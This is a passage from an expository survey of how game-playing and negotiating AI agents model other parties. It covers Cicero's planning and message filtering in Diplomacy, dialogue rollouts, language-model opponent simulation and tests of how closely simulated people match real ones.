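In each run, the policy computed for Cicero represents what the player being modeled could expect Cicero to do. This seems to be what Meta AI means when it says that Cicero predicts what other players think its policy will be.

Predicting the orders of the six other players separately misses deals they have made with each other. Suppose Germany has secretly agreed to support a French move into either Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero does not know which. With separate predictions, half of the combinations have France moving into one region while Germany supports a move into the other. Cicero therefore samples 1,000 combinations of orders and reweights them using a policy that has learned which orders tend to go together. If that policy gives each matching pair a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25, the weight of the matching pairs doubles and the weight of the mismatched pairs falls to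 zero.

### Intents and messages

Cicero now chooses the orders that do best against its predictions of the other players' orders. To write to England, it also needs to pick a set of England's orders to discuss. It considers only sets that are at least a tenth as probable as England's most likely one, both in the piKL prediction and in a model of what people would bring up at that point in the conversation, and picks the one that is best for Cicero. The two sets of orders, along with likely orders for the next turn or so, form the intent of the message.

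Cicero's intents specify only moves. They cannot represent feelings or the purposes a person might have in writing to England, such as calming it down or finding out what it knows. Bakhtin and colleagues considered intents that would also set a tone or cover a third player's moves, but decided against them partly because such intents are harder to identify in human messages and harder for the planner to choose.

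The dialogue model, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, learned from the human games to turn intents into messages. The messages in those games were not labelled with intents, so the researchers trained another model to infer them. Players' final orders were not a reliable guide to their intents, because players lie and change their minds, so the researchers removed the 5 per cent of turns that looked least honest from the intent model's training data. They identified these turns by estimating how likely the next turn was to begin with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". They also added invented messages in which both players confirmed their orders. On 194 hand-labelled messages, the inferred intents contained the orders under discussion 97 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for a simpler version.

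Two expert players from the research team then rated messages for 126 positions without knowing which version of the dialogue model had written them.

| The dialogue model's input | Fits the position | Fits Cicero's plan | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and position | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, position and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

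Many messages still contained mistakes, so Cicero filters them before sending. Sixteen classifiers check for nonsense, such as references to moves that never happened. They caught 83 per cent of the nonsensical messages in a test set of 362 messages, and rejected 53 per cent of the dialogue model's messages in the games with people. Another filter rejects messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 65 per cent of the 20 that contradicted the plan but also rejected 24 per cent of the others.

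Cicero recomputes its plan whenever it sends or receives a message and submits the latest version when the turn ends. When planning, it gives a small bonus to orders that fit the conversation. An order that is ten times as probable as an alternative under the anchor policy gains the equivalent of 0.7 percentage points of the final score. Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero's dialogue "largely honest", though a plan can change after Cicero has described it.

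### Predicted orders and unpredicted replies

None of the models that Brown and colleagues list writes the other players' replies during play, although popular descriptions of Cicero sometimes say that it predicts what they will say. Bakhtin and colleagues judged that simulating conversations would take too much computation in self-play training, which covers a huge number of turns. They relied instead on the traces that conversations leave in human orders. If France and Germany often attack the same region together, a model trained to imitate all the players' joint orders will reproduce the pattern without simulating any conversation.

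The last of Cicero's main filters does estimate what a message will achieve, but only through its effect on the recipient's orders:

1. Cicero adds the candidate message to the conversation, as if it had already sent it.
2. The clone produces a new anchor policy for the recipient, and piKL produces a new prediction of the recipient's orders.
3. Cicero calculates the expected value of its own planned orders against that prediction.

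Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cicero's expected score is 0.20 if Germany supports its move and 0.15 otherwise. A message that makes the probability of support 0.6 gives an expected score of 0.18, and one that makes it 0.3 gives 0.165. When the highest and lowest scores among eight candidate messages differ by at least 0.007, or by a factor of 1.1, Cicero discards the three lowest-scoring messages and picks at random from the rest. Expert players preferred the accepted message to the rejected one in 62 per cent of the pairs where they had a preference.

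The filter can therefore stop Cicero from telling Germany about a planned attack on Germany. It does not account for Germany's possible replies, such as a question or a better offer. Cicero takes a reply into account only once it arrives.

### The simulated players' minds

The abstract of the Cicero paper describes the system as "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations". The table shows what this inference consists of.

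| Feature of another player | How Cicero represents it |
|---|---|
| Intentions | Probabilities for up to 35 sets of orders |
| Desires | A high final score, plus a pull towards usual human play |
| Knowledge | The board, past orders and the conversation with Cicero |
| Honesty | No explicit judgement of whether a message is a lie |
| Emotions, trust and grudges | No separate representation |
| Long-term relationships | No model of how dialogue affects them |

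The represented states interact. The messages England has received change the anchor policy, which together with the value function determines England's predicted orders. This makes the model richer than a probability distribution over player types. But every simulated player has the same goal, apart from how closely they follow the anchor policy. A person who would give up points to take revenge on Turkey can appear in the model only if the anchor policy has learned to predict such orders.

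The clone may well have learned something like that. In the example of the war with England, an angry reply raised the predicted probability of an attack, so the network must respond to signs of hostility. It might also store a lasting estimate of how hostile England is, as the cooking agent's memory stored its partner's speed. But the planner receives only the probabilities of orders.

The value function represents even less about relationships, because its inputs include the board and recent orders but no messages. It could learn that players who have just lost a centre tend to strike back, but not that breaking a promise to a trusting ally has worse consequences than attacking a player who expected it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero reasons about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders.

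The piKL rounds adjust the probabilities of orders but do not simulate a person's train of thought. Afterwards, Cicero keeps little beyond the messages and past orders, and it computes new predictions from them when the conversation changes.

### Tests of piKL without conversation

Jacob and colleagues first tested planning that stays close to a model of human play in the chess experiments with Maia described earlier, and in Go with a model trained on professional games. In AlphaZero's search formula, a large c keeps the search close to the policy it starts from, much as a large λ does in piKL. The table shows how the percentage of correctly predicted human moves changed with c.

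| Players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Some search improved the predictions, but search with too weak an anchor made them worse than no search. A smaller c gave the best predictions for stronger chess players, which fits the idea that they plan more. Some settings that improved prediction also won more than 90 per cent of games against the same model without search. In Diplomacy without messages, piKL predicted human orders as well as a behavioural clone and played much better.

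Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) then used piKL in self-play to train Diplodocus for this silent version of the game, as described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They entered two variants and two comparison programs in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that one player was a program, but not which one. The ranks are among the 43 participants, people and programs, who played at least five games.

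| Program | How it trained | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play near a human anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a much weaker anchor for some simulated players | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to a human clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the tournament results do not clearly distinguish Diplodocus from BRBot or the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA is superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where nobody needs allies, but it did badly among people, whose habits it had never learned.

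Diplodocus expects other players to follow human habits more closely than it does. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, recalls a game in which Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early. People often treat that as an act of war, but Diplodocus finished in an extremely strong position.

### Cicero's games with people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each negotiation. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. The opponents did not know they were playing against an AI, and none of their in-game messages suggested that they suspected it.

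These results do not show how much of Cicero's success came from understanding people through conversation. Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero submitted with those it would have given before any talk that turn. Talking raised successful coordination of support between Cicero and another player from 2.1 to 2.6 moves per game. The human players in the same games averaged 3.5.

In games between programs, the content of the messages made little difference. Against six programs that imitated people, Cicero scored 13.7 per cent when it could not send messages and 32.0 per cent when it could. It scored slightly more, 35.5 per cent, when it wrote them without intents, and 50.4 per cent when it sent about four times as many. The imitators had learned that friendly messages usually accompany friendly behaviour, so an opponent that sent many messages could exploit them. Against six copies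 of Cicero, the extra messages raised the score only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent.

An independent test suggests that Cicero's strength comes mainly from strategy. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 games in which two to four people played against several copies of Cicero, and Cicero won 20. They also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero with different abilities to communicate. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 more supply centres on average, while the best form of communication gained 0.2 more than sending random messages, a difference that could be due to chance.

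In the games with people, the researchers recorded each player's plans before negotiation and checked whether a suggestion changed them. When a suggestion went beyond a person's original plans, that person adopted it 21.1 per cent of the time if it came from another person, but only 10.9 per cent of the time if it came from Cicero. The software that detected the suggestions made errors, but the difference is large.

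These players knew that some of their opponents were copies of Cicero, and became fairly good at telling which. They marked 273 of roughly 5,150 messages to Cicero as lies (5.3 per cent), compared with 45 of 2,276 messages to each other (2.0 per cent). Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief that Cicero does not hold grudges. If so, leaving grudges out of an agent gives people less reason to be honest with it.

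### Relationships in later language-model players

Some newer Diplomacy agents do keep an explicit record of relationships. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents software that lets general-purpose language models play without special training. Each model has a list of goals, a private diary and a label for every other player, from "Enemy" through "Neutral" to "Ally". It updates the labels after each round of negotiation and reads them and the diary before its next decision. A betrayal can therefore affect its decisions many turns later, as a stated reason for distrust.

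The labels can also change without good reason. In one experiment, every other player began by regarding Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve its standing. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. An apology would have influenced Cicero only by changing the predicted orders, and piKL would then have checked whether those orders suited Turkey. The other players all used the same small model, Mistral-Small, so other models may be harder to persuade.

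A record of friendships may even make a player do worse. OpenAI's o3 did much better than another language model, Kimi-K2, when neither could send messages, but had no clear advantage when both could. Other players liked o3 even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends. They did not test this by removing the friendship labels.

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) adds the lie detection that Cicero lacks. It uses Cicero's value function to find proposals that look too good to be true, and trains a classifier on these values and the text of the message. The classifier detects human lies more accurately than a version of the language model Llama 3 trained for the task. It classifies one message at a time, so a player would still have to combine its output with a lasting opinion of the sender.

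Other recent work gives each player a persona. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a Diplomacy variant set in ancient China, with personas drawn from historical and philosophical texts. A persona describes the player who has it, so it does not by itself give the other players a better model of that player.

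Language models can also mention other players' intentions without using them in planning. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) used a language model to rate 1,864 Diplomacy messages for features such as references to other players' intentions. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest score for such references, about 0.47, but most of the models lacked the flexibility of skilled human negotiators. Allowing negotiation often had unexpected effects on strong planners such as OpenAI's o1. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language-model players focus more on who wins than on the dialogue, which makes it hard to tell whether a player's diary entry about a treacherous neighbour affects its later orders.

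## Language models that play the other party while planning

Unlike Cicero, some planners write the other party's possible replies themselves and compare the resulting conversations. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced this technique as "dialogue rollouts" five years before Cicero.

### Dialogue rollouts

Lewis and colleagues recorded 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player had private values for the items, which always added up to 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Lewis and colleagues then trained a small network to predict a whole dialogue from one player's point of view, including the other player's words.

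Because the network predicts both sides, it can continue a conversation by itself. Before sending a message, the program does the following:

1. It drafts 10 possible messages.
2. For each draft, it writes five complete continuations, with its own lines and the partner's.
3. It works out how many points each continuation would earn and sends the draft with the highest average.

The program thus simulates 50 endings to the conversation for every message it sends. If the partner speaks three more times in each, the network generates 150 partner turns to choose one message.

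The network's input includes the planner's values but not the partner's. The planner's values still give a clue to what the partner wants, because every item is worth something to at least one player. If balls are worthless to the planner, for example, the partner must want them.

The table shows how four versions of the program performed against the basic imitation network and against people. Two versions were also trained with reinforcement learning against the imitation network.

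| Version | Points against imitator | Deals with imitator | Points against people | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 88% | 4.7 | 77% |
| With rollouts | 7.3 | 93% | 5.2 | 72% |
| With practice | 7.1 | 90% | 4.3 | 67% |
| With practice and rollouts | 8.3 | 94% | 4.6 | 57% |

Rollouts alone added 1.9 points against the imitator, the same network that played the partner in those rollouts, but only 0.5 against people. Lewis and colleagues found that people often accepted getting nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent, and the simulated partner did not capture this well.

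The program also often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated people. In the recorded dialogues, messages that began this way usually came at the end, and partners seldom haggled further. The simulated partner had probably learned this pattern, which made the tactic look effective. Cicero's clone made a similar mistake when it treated a message thanking someone for a promise as evidence that the promise had been made.

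### Simulating a particular opponent

Liu and colleagues use general-purpose language models to try to simulate the specific opponent the planner is facing, whereas the 2017 network simulated a typical partner. In their version of the bargain with a hidden cost and budget, the seller's cost is 43 and the buyer's budget is 63, so they have 20 to split. In a second game, each player holds 25 units of a resource they value at 0.5 each and 5 units of one they value at 2.5. The other player has the opposite holdings and values, so each would gain 50 by trading all 25 units of the resource they value less for the other's 25.

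The same two players meet repeatedly, with up to ten turns per negotiation. A planner can therefore learn about its opponent, but language models don't necessarily do so. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with the full record available, their results in the last five negotiations were mostly similar to those in the first five.

Liu and colleagues add a simulation before each of the planner's turns:

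1. The planner's model reviews the past negotiations and thinks of five strategies, such as matching the opponent's concessions or proposing a fair split. It drafts a message and an offer for each.
2. A second model, told to speak as the opponent, answers the first draft. The planner's model replies, and the two continue until they reach a deal or the negotiation fails.
3. The program repeats this for the other four drafts, then sends the one that earned the most in simulation.

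The method adapts fictitious play to free text. It replaces the tally of the opponent's past moves with a model that speaks as the opponent, and the exact best response with a choice among five drafts.

The second model receives the rules of the game and the record of what both sides have said. Before each simulated reply, it has to summarize how the opponent has behaved so far. For example, it might write that this buyer rejects the first offer and then raises its own in small steps. The paper defines the model's input as including neither side's private figures, so the simulated buyer has to act on a budget inferred from the real buyer's behaviour.

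The instructions also tell the model to assume the best outcome for the planner when it is unsure how the opponent would respond. This idea comes from reinforcement learning, where optimism about untried actions encourages exploration. Suppose a seller has always sold at 50 and doesn't know whether the buyer would pay 58. An optimistic simulation predicts that the buyer will, so the seller asks for 58 and finds out. A refusal then improves later predictions. A pessimistic simulation could keep the seller at 50 forever. In a one-time negotiation, however, the same optimism could lose the seller the deal, and the seller would have no later chance to use what it learned.

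The planner and the simulated opponent normally run on the same language model. When the real opponent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Liu and colleagues used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the simulation, to avoid what they call self-modelling bias. If the simulation had used the same model as the real opponent, it could have predicted the opponent's replies well without learning anything from the record, an advantage that a planner facing a person would not have.

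### How much the simulation helps

The table shows how much reward several methods added in the buyer–seller game, compared with the same model's unaided play. The figures are averages over ten runs, with margins of roughly 1 to 3 points.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4 as buyer / seller | Qwen3 as buyer / seller | Llama 3.3 as buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge model picks a draft | 0.7 / 2.1 | 4.1 / 18.1 | −1.8 / 10.6 |
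| Simulation in a single chain of thought | 0.0 / 1.4 | 2.6 / 11.1 | 0.3 / 5.3 |
| Separate opponent model, independent drafts | −1.2 / 2.8 | 1.6 / 11.6 | −1.8 / −1.3 |
| Separate opponent model, drafts from five strategies | 3.0 / 2.8 | 10.0 / 18.5 | 4.8 / 14.7 |

Across both games, the full method had the highest average gain in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also did best in all six tests in which Gemini played against Claude, Qwen or Llama. But simulating the opponent's replies accounts for only part of this advantage. When Qwen was the seller, a judge that simulated nothing did almost as well. As the third row shows, simulation usually added much less when the planner sampled its drafts independently, presumably because the drafts were too alike for the choice between them to matter.

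The second row reports a test of whether the method needs a separate opponent model. One model lists the drafts, writes out both sides of each imagined negotiation in its own reasoning, and scores each draft. This was sometimes competitive with the full method. With Gemini as buyer against Claude, it gained 5.5, compared with 6.9 for the full method. One possible weakness is that the model writes the opponent's lines with the planner's own cost or budget in the same text, so the imagined opponent may react to facts that the real one can't know. A separate model lets the designer control what information the simulated opponent receives.

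Training can improve this kind of internal prediction. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models learned from examples written by GPT-5.2 to infer the counterpart's preferences and anticipate its reply before acting. These models predicted and negotiated better than models trained on the same kind of examples without the explicit reasoning.

All the opponents in Liu and colleagues' experiments were language models, so the results do not show how well a language model's simulation of the other party would match a real person.

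### From simulation errors to losses

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a flawed simulation can mislead the planner. Scale the rewards to run from 0 to 1. At each of the opponent's turns, let ε be the largest possible difference between the probabilities that the real and the simulated opponent assign to any set of replies. Then

error in a draft's expected value ≤ sum of ε over the opponent's remaining turns

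If the opponent has four turns left and ε is 0.02 at each, the expected value of a draft is off by at most 0.08 of the 20 units at stake, or 1.6 units. Using a single rollout adds random error.

The loss from choosing the wrong draft can be twice the error in any one estimate, because the simulation may underrate the best draft and overrate another. Suppose only one reply remains and ε is 0.1. Draft A is worth 0.6 and draft B is worth 0.4, but the simulation values both at 0.5. If the planner picks B, it loses 0.2. The paper's bound on the planner's loss omits this factor of two.

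In practice, ε is likely to be large because it depends on the exact wording of messages. If a real buyer writes "55 is my limit" and a simulated one writes "I can't go above 55", the replies count as different, even though they may have the same effect on the seller. So although the theorem shows how errors add up over a negotiation, it gives little assurance about any particular simulation in free text.

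### Fifty imagined turns for five real ones

The simulated opponent can speak much more than the real one. Suppose a negotiation lasts ten turns, the planner moves second, and it runs only one rollout for each of its five drafts.

| Planner's turn | Opponent's turns still to come | Imagined opponent turns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 × 3 = 15 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| 8 | 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
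| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the planner moves second, the real opponent speaks five times and the simulated opponent speaks up to 50 times, or fewer if some of the imagined negotiations end early. The maximum rises to 75 if the planner moves first. With five rollouts per draft, as in *Deal or No Deal?*, it is 250 for a planner that moves second. The model also writes its thoughts about the opponent's behaviour before each simulated reply.

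More drafts require more imagined turns but don't always improve the result. With Gemini, four drafts used about 11 times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as unaided play and gained 12.1, while ten drafts used about 29 times as many and gained 12.7.

In the main method, the planner's ordinary model generates the imagined replies. The planner could instead run a full simulation before each imagined reply, with five more drafts each time. Liu and colleagues tried this nesting only in limited settings because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of levels.

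### Testing hypotheses written in words

A planner can also use a language model to describe the other agent without speaking for it. *Hypothetical Minds* (Cross, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write guesses about another player's strategy and then check them against what the player does.

One of their games is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around collecting coloured resources before they confront each other. The model might guess that an opponent always plays rock, or that it plays whatever would have beaten the planner's last choice. Each guess predicts the opponent's next play. If the prediction is right, the reward r is 1, and if it is wrong, r is −1. The program then updates the guess's score V:

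V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

A guess's score starts at 0 and rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and then 0.76 after four correct predictions in a row. Once the score passes 0.7, the planner treats the guess as confirmed and bases its strategy on it. A single wrong prediction always takes the score back below 0.7, since even a score of 1 drops to 0.4. If no guess scores above 0.7, the planner normally uses the newest one.

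The program keeps testing the five best earlier guesses and shows them to the language model when the model writes a new one. In a game with eight players, the program keeps a separate set of guesses for each of the other seven.

This resembles the probability distribution over patient and impatient sellers, but the language model can add new types during the game, so an engineer does not have to foresee, for example, a seller who refuses every low offer. The scores are only a rough substitute for probabilities, and the method still fails if the model never generates the right description.

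Cross and colleagues tested the program in 30 scenarios across four games. It beat the other language-model agents overall in every game. In rock-paper-scissors, its rewards were near zero or negative while it gathered information. They began to rise once it had written a good guess, increased sharply just before it confirmed that guess, and stayed high afterwards. Without the scoring, GPT-4 guessed correctly only some of the time.

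In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent trained by reinforcement learning did best overall. Fixed rules such as "always defect" can score well in that game without identifying the opponent. The language-model agent was also less efficient at moving and collecting resources.

Jiang and Wang note that the other players were all scripted programs. A description like "always plays rock" can be complete and correct for such a program, but it rarely is for a person.

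### Rehearsing with a described user

Some dialogue planners have a language model play the user from a written description. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) traces this work back to GDP-Zero, a 2023 program that ran a tree search over conversations generated by a language model. *UP-NRPA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent planner, which starts with a user profile that combines personality traits with a decision-making style. GPT-5 expands the profile into a fuller description. It might describe an agreeable person who puts off decisions. When the planner is bargaining or asking for a charity donation, the simulated user also resists, for instance by stalling, questioning the other side's claims or appealing for sympathy.

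The planner has a fixed list of conversational strategies, each with a weight. It repeatedly generates a complete dialogue with the simulated user, scores it, and shifts the weights towards the strategies in the best dialogue so far. If three strategies have equal weights and the best dialogue uses the first one once, a step size of 1 raises that strategy's probability from 33 to 58 per cent. The simplest version of the search generates up to 20 complete dialogues.

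In one bargaining test, the planner played the buyer using GPT-4o mini. It reached a deal in 97.9 per cent of cases and scored 0.91 on a scale where 0 is the seller's target price and 1 is the buyer's. An earlier version of the search without portraits always reached a deal but scored 0.64. These results are only loosely comparable, because the newer planner faced users with portraits who actively resisted.

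These results come from simulated users. The planner apparently rehearsed and was tested with the same kind of role-play, based on the same portraits, so its near-perfect success rates are weak evidence of how it would perform with people. Three human judges compared some of its replies with those of the earlier version, but they did not negotiate with it. A related danger is that a planner trained with compliant users will fail with difficult ones. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* addresses this by also training the simulated user to resist.

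In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) model the simulated user more explicitly, storing the user's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions separately and updating them during the conversation. The program first classifies each message from the planner. An attempt to influence the user can change all four, while a question or a friendly remark changes only the emotions. A language model proposes changes to the beliefs, desires and intentions, and fixed rules limit those changes according to how this user tends to process arguments.

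The program saves the simulated user's complete state before each of the planner's turns, so it can later restore that state and try a different message. For each bargaining dialogue, it returns to two saved points and plays out three extra continuations from each, producing six alternative endings. For each emotional support dialogue, it returns to four points and produces 12.

Ma and colleagues use these simulations to train a dialogue model, which then works without them. In bargaining, training raised the model's score from 0.44 to 0.49. The score still reached 0.48 when the part of the system that estimates values was not given the user's mental state, so this explicit information added only a little.

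### Description, voice and network

The methods differ in how much psychology they include and in how they use it.

| Method | Mental states represented | How they interact | Run as a process | What persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and colleagues | None explicitly | Inside the network, if at all | Yes, word by word | Nothing from a rollout except its score |
| Liu and colleagues | Any that the summary of behaviour mentions | Inside the network | Yes, turn by turn | The record of real negotiations |
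| Cross and colleagues | Mostly a strategy or goal | A description leads to a predicted action | No | Scored descriptions |
| Wang and colleagues | Personality, decision style and resistance | Inside the network | Yes, turn by turn | The portrait |
| Ma and colleagues | Beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions | Partly through explicit rules | Yes, turn by turn | The user's state, which the program can restore |

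A language model can describe almost any mental state, but a particular simulation may use very few. Liu and colleagues' simulated buyer might say only "I can offer 52", and the thoughts the model writes beforehand might mention nothing but past prices. Even if those thoughts describe the buyer as impatient, that description may not affect the offer.

The planner also soon discards the simulated buyer's experiences. If one draft message offends him and he walks out, the planner keeps only a reward of zero and tries the next draft on a simulated buyer who has never heard the first. Ma and colleagues' simulated user can carry an emotion from one turn to the next, but restoring a saved state erases everything that happened after that state was saved.

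Such a planner can contain a written description of a person, a voice that speaks as that person, and the network that produces both. The description is text, such as a portrait or the sentence "this player always plays rock", and can sit unused in a file. The voice is the words the network generates in that person's role, and it lasts only as long as the simulated conversation. *Hypothetical Minds* has descriptions but no voices, while the 2017 rollouts include a voice for the partner without describing them.

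A single network can write in many voices. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) tests chat models by changing only the label that marks whose turn it is, so that a model has to write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In most of Liu and colleagues' experiments, one network wrote the lines of both the planner and its simulated opponent. They could also have Flash-Lite play the opponent with the same instructions. A network's ability to portray a grieving or frightened person does not show that the buyer it is playing is grieving or frightened.

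The distinction also affects how one would count simulated people. In the ten-turn negotiation above, one network can produce up to 50 opponent turns across 20 separate rollouts, all imitating the same real buyer. Someone who thought such a simulation could have a mind would still have to decide whether the planner had simulated one buyer or 20.

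## How closely simulated people match real ones

A planner choosing between two prices needs to know how the buyer would respond to each. It could know that she is annoyed, and have a record of getting good deals, but still be unable to predict her responses. Jiang and Wang therefore distinguish three tests of a system that models people: inferring a current mental state, predicting a response to a chosen action, and achieving a good outcome.

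They examined 113 works published from 1999 to 2026 and classified the main evaluation in 106 of them.

| What the main evaluation tests | Works |
|---|---|
| Inferring another agent's current mental state | 25 |
| Achieving a goal | 40 |
| Predicting what follows the actions in recorded data | 32 |
| Measuring a real person's response to an action that the system or experimenter chose | 9 |

Only two of the nine works in the last row also scored a forecast of the person's response. One, from 2014, predicted how learners in an educational game would do after a randomly chosen next step. The other, from 2020, predicted how much people would trust a robot after watching it succeed or fail at a different task. Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works on language models and found none that scored such a forecast. They assembled the sample themselves and found both qualifying studies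 only through a targeted search, so they may have missed others.

In the 2014 study, the forecasts improved while the policy chosen with them earned less reward.

Predicting recorded behaviour is a weaker test because people have reasons for the moves they make. Suppose half of all buyers are keen and accept 80 per cent of the time, while the rest are reluctant and accept 20 per cent of the time. The seller's moves don't affect either rate. Sellers can hear how keen a buyer is, and they concede to 90 per cent of keen buyers but only 10 per cent of reluctant ones. In a written record that leaves out tone of voice, buyers accept 74 per cent of the time after a concession and 26 per cent of the time without one. A model trained on this record would learn that conceding almost triples the chance of a sale, when it makes no difference. Choosing the seller's moves at random would expose the error.

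### What language models infer about each other

Negotiations between language models allow a precise test of the first kind, because researchers can set the hidden preferences. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, ran 160 negotiations over job offers and supply contracts, using two families of models. Each negotiation had five issues with five options each, and each side had a private table of points. The sides had opposite interests on one issue and wanted the same outcome on another. They could gain by trading concessions on two more, and the last mattered little to either. The researchers could calculate the value of all 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals.

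The conversations looked competent, and 96.2 per cent ended in agreement. But the average deal left 20.5 per cent of the available joint value unclaimed, and 76.6 per cent of deals missed the outcome both sides wanted on the shared issue. Picking at random from the deals acceptable to both sides would have left 24.1 per cent unclaimed and missed the shared outcome about as often.

Li and colleagues then ran 2,880 probes on the frozen transcripts. In each probe, a language model read a transcript and reported what one party wanted. When the model took the other negotiator's role and had that side's points, it identified the partner's top priority 51.2 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Its estimate of the lowest score the partner would accept was off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. Its stated confidence was almost the same whether it was right or wrong.

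Other probes gave the transcript to an uninvolved reader and changed only that reader's interests. The reader identified the partner's top priority in 66.6 per cent of cases when its interests matched the partner's and in 51.6 per cent when they were inverted. The partner's words and offers were identical in both cases, so the 15-point difference must come from the reader projecting its own interests onto the partner. Rewriting the partner's messages in a different tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and labelling the partner as senior or junior did not change it.

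A planner that simulates its counterpart could also project its own aims onto it. Liu and colleagues kept the planner's private figures out of the simulated opponent's input, which should limit this projection. A benchmark in which the two parties happen to want similar things will also make a model look more perceptive than it is.

The reader did better when asked what the partner believed the reader's top priority was. Its answer matched the partner's stated belief 72.5 per cent of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the models track the conversation better than the preferences behind it. However, the study involved no people, and a single language model answered all the probes. The model was in effect predicting its own reading of the same transcript, which may explain much of the 72.5 per cent.

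Xie and colleagues found a related gap in their hide-and-seek game, where GPT-5.4 made much better choices when told the opponent's true beliefs. Over the same 54 decisions, this information reduced the mean squared error of its forecasts from 0.043 to 0.015. In a separate test where it was not told the opponent's beliefs, its own reports of them had an error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 from always guessing one half. GPT-5.4 had little trouble with the calculation itself. Given the opponent's exact rules, it computed the probability of the next action to within 0.001 in 96.3 per cent of cases.

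Training only partly helped a smaller model. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast opponents using inputs that described the opponent's type and settings. When they removed the description, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. They then trained the model further with the description missing from half of the examples. This gave an error about a third lower than the same amount of further training with the description in every example, but it made forecasts of the simplest opponent worse.

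Good play can hide such errors because the game has only two actions. A seeker who thinks the opponent has a 55 per cent chance of going left makes the same choice as one who thinks the chance is 95 per cent. In bargaining, the difference often matters. Suppose a seller can take a certain profit of 20 or make an offer that earns 30 if accepted and nothing if rejected. The offer is worth 16.5 on average if the chance of acceptance is 55 per cent and 28.5 if it is 95 per cent, so the seller should make it only in the second case.

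### Interview-based simulations of 1,052 people

Researchers have also built simulations of particular people and compared them with the originals. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their life and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, completed a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview, so the researchers could measure how consistent each person's responses were.

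To simulate a person, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 some of that person's self-reports and told it to answer as the person would. The input never included the person's answer to the question being predicted. In the table, the error in the games is the average distance between the simulated and real choices on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Information about the person | Survey answers correct | Correlation for personality traits | Error in economic games |
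|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| A short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| The real person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.95 | 0.21 |

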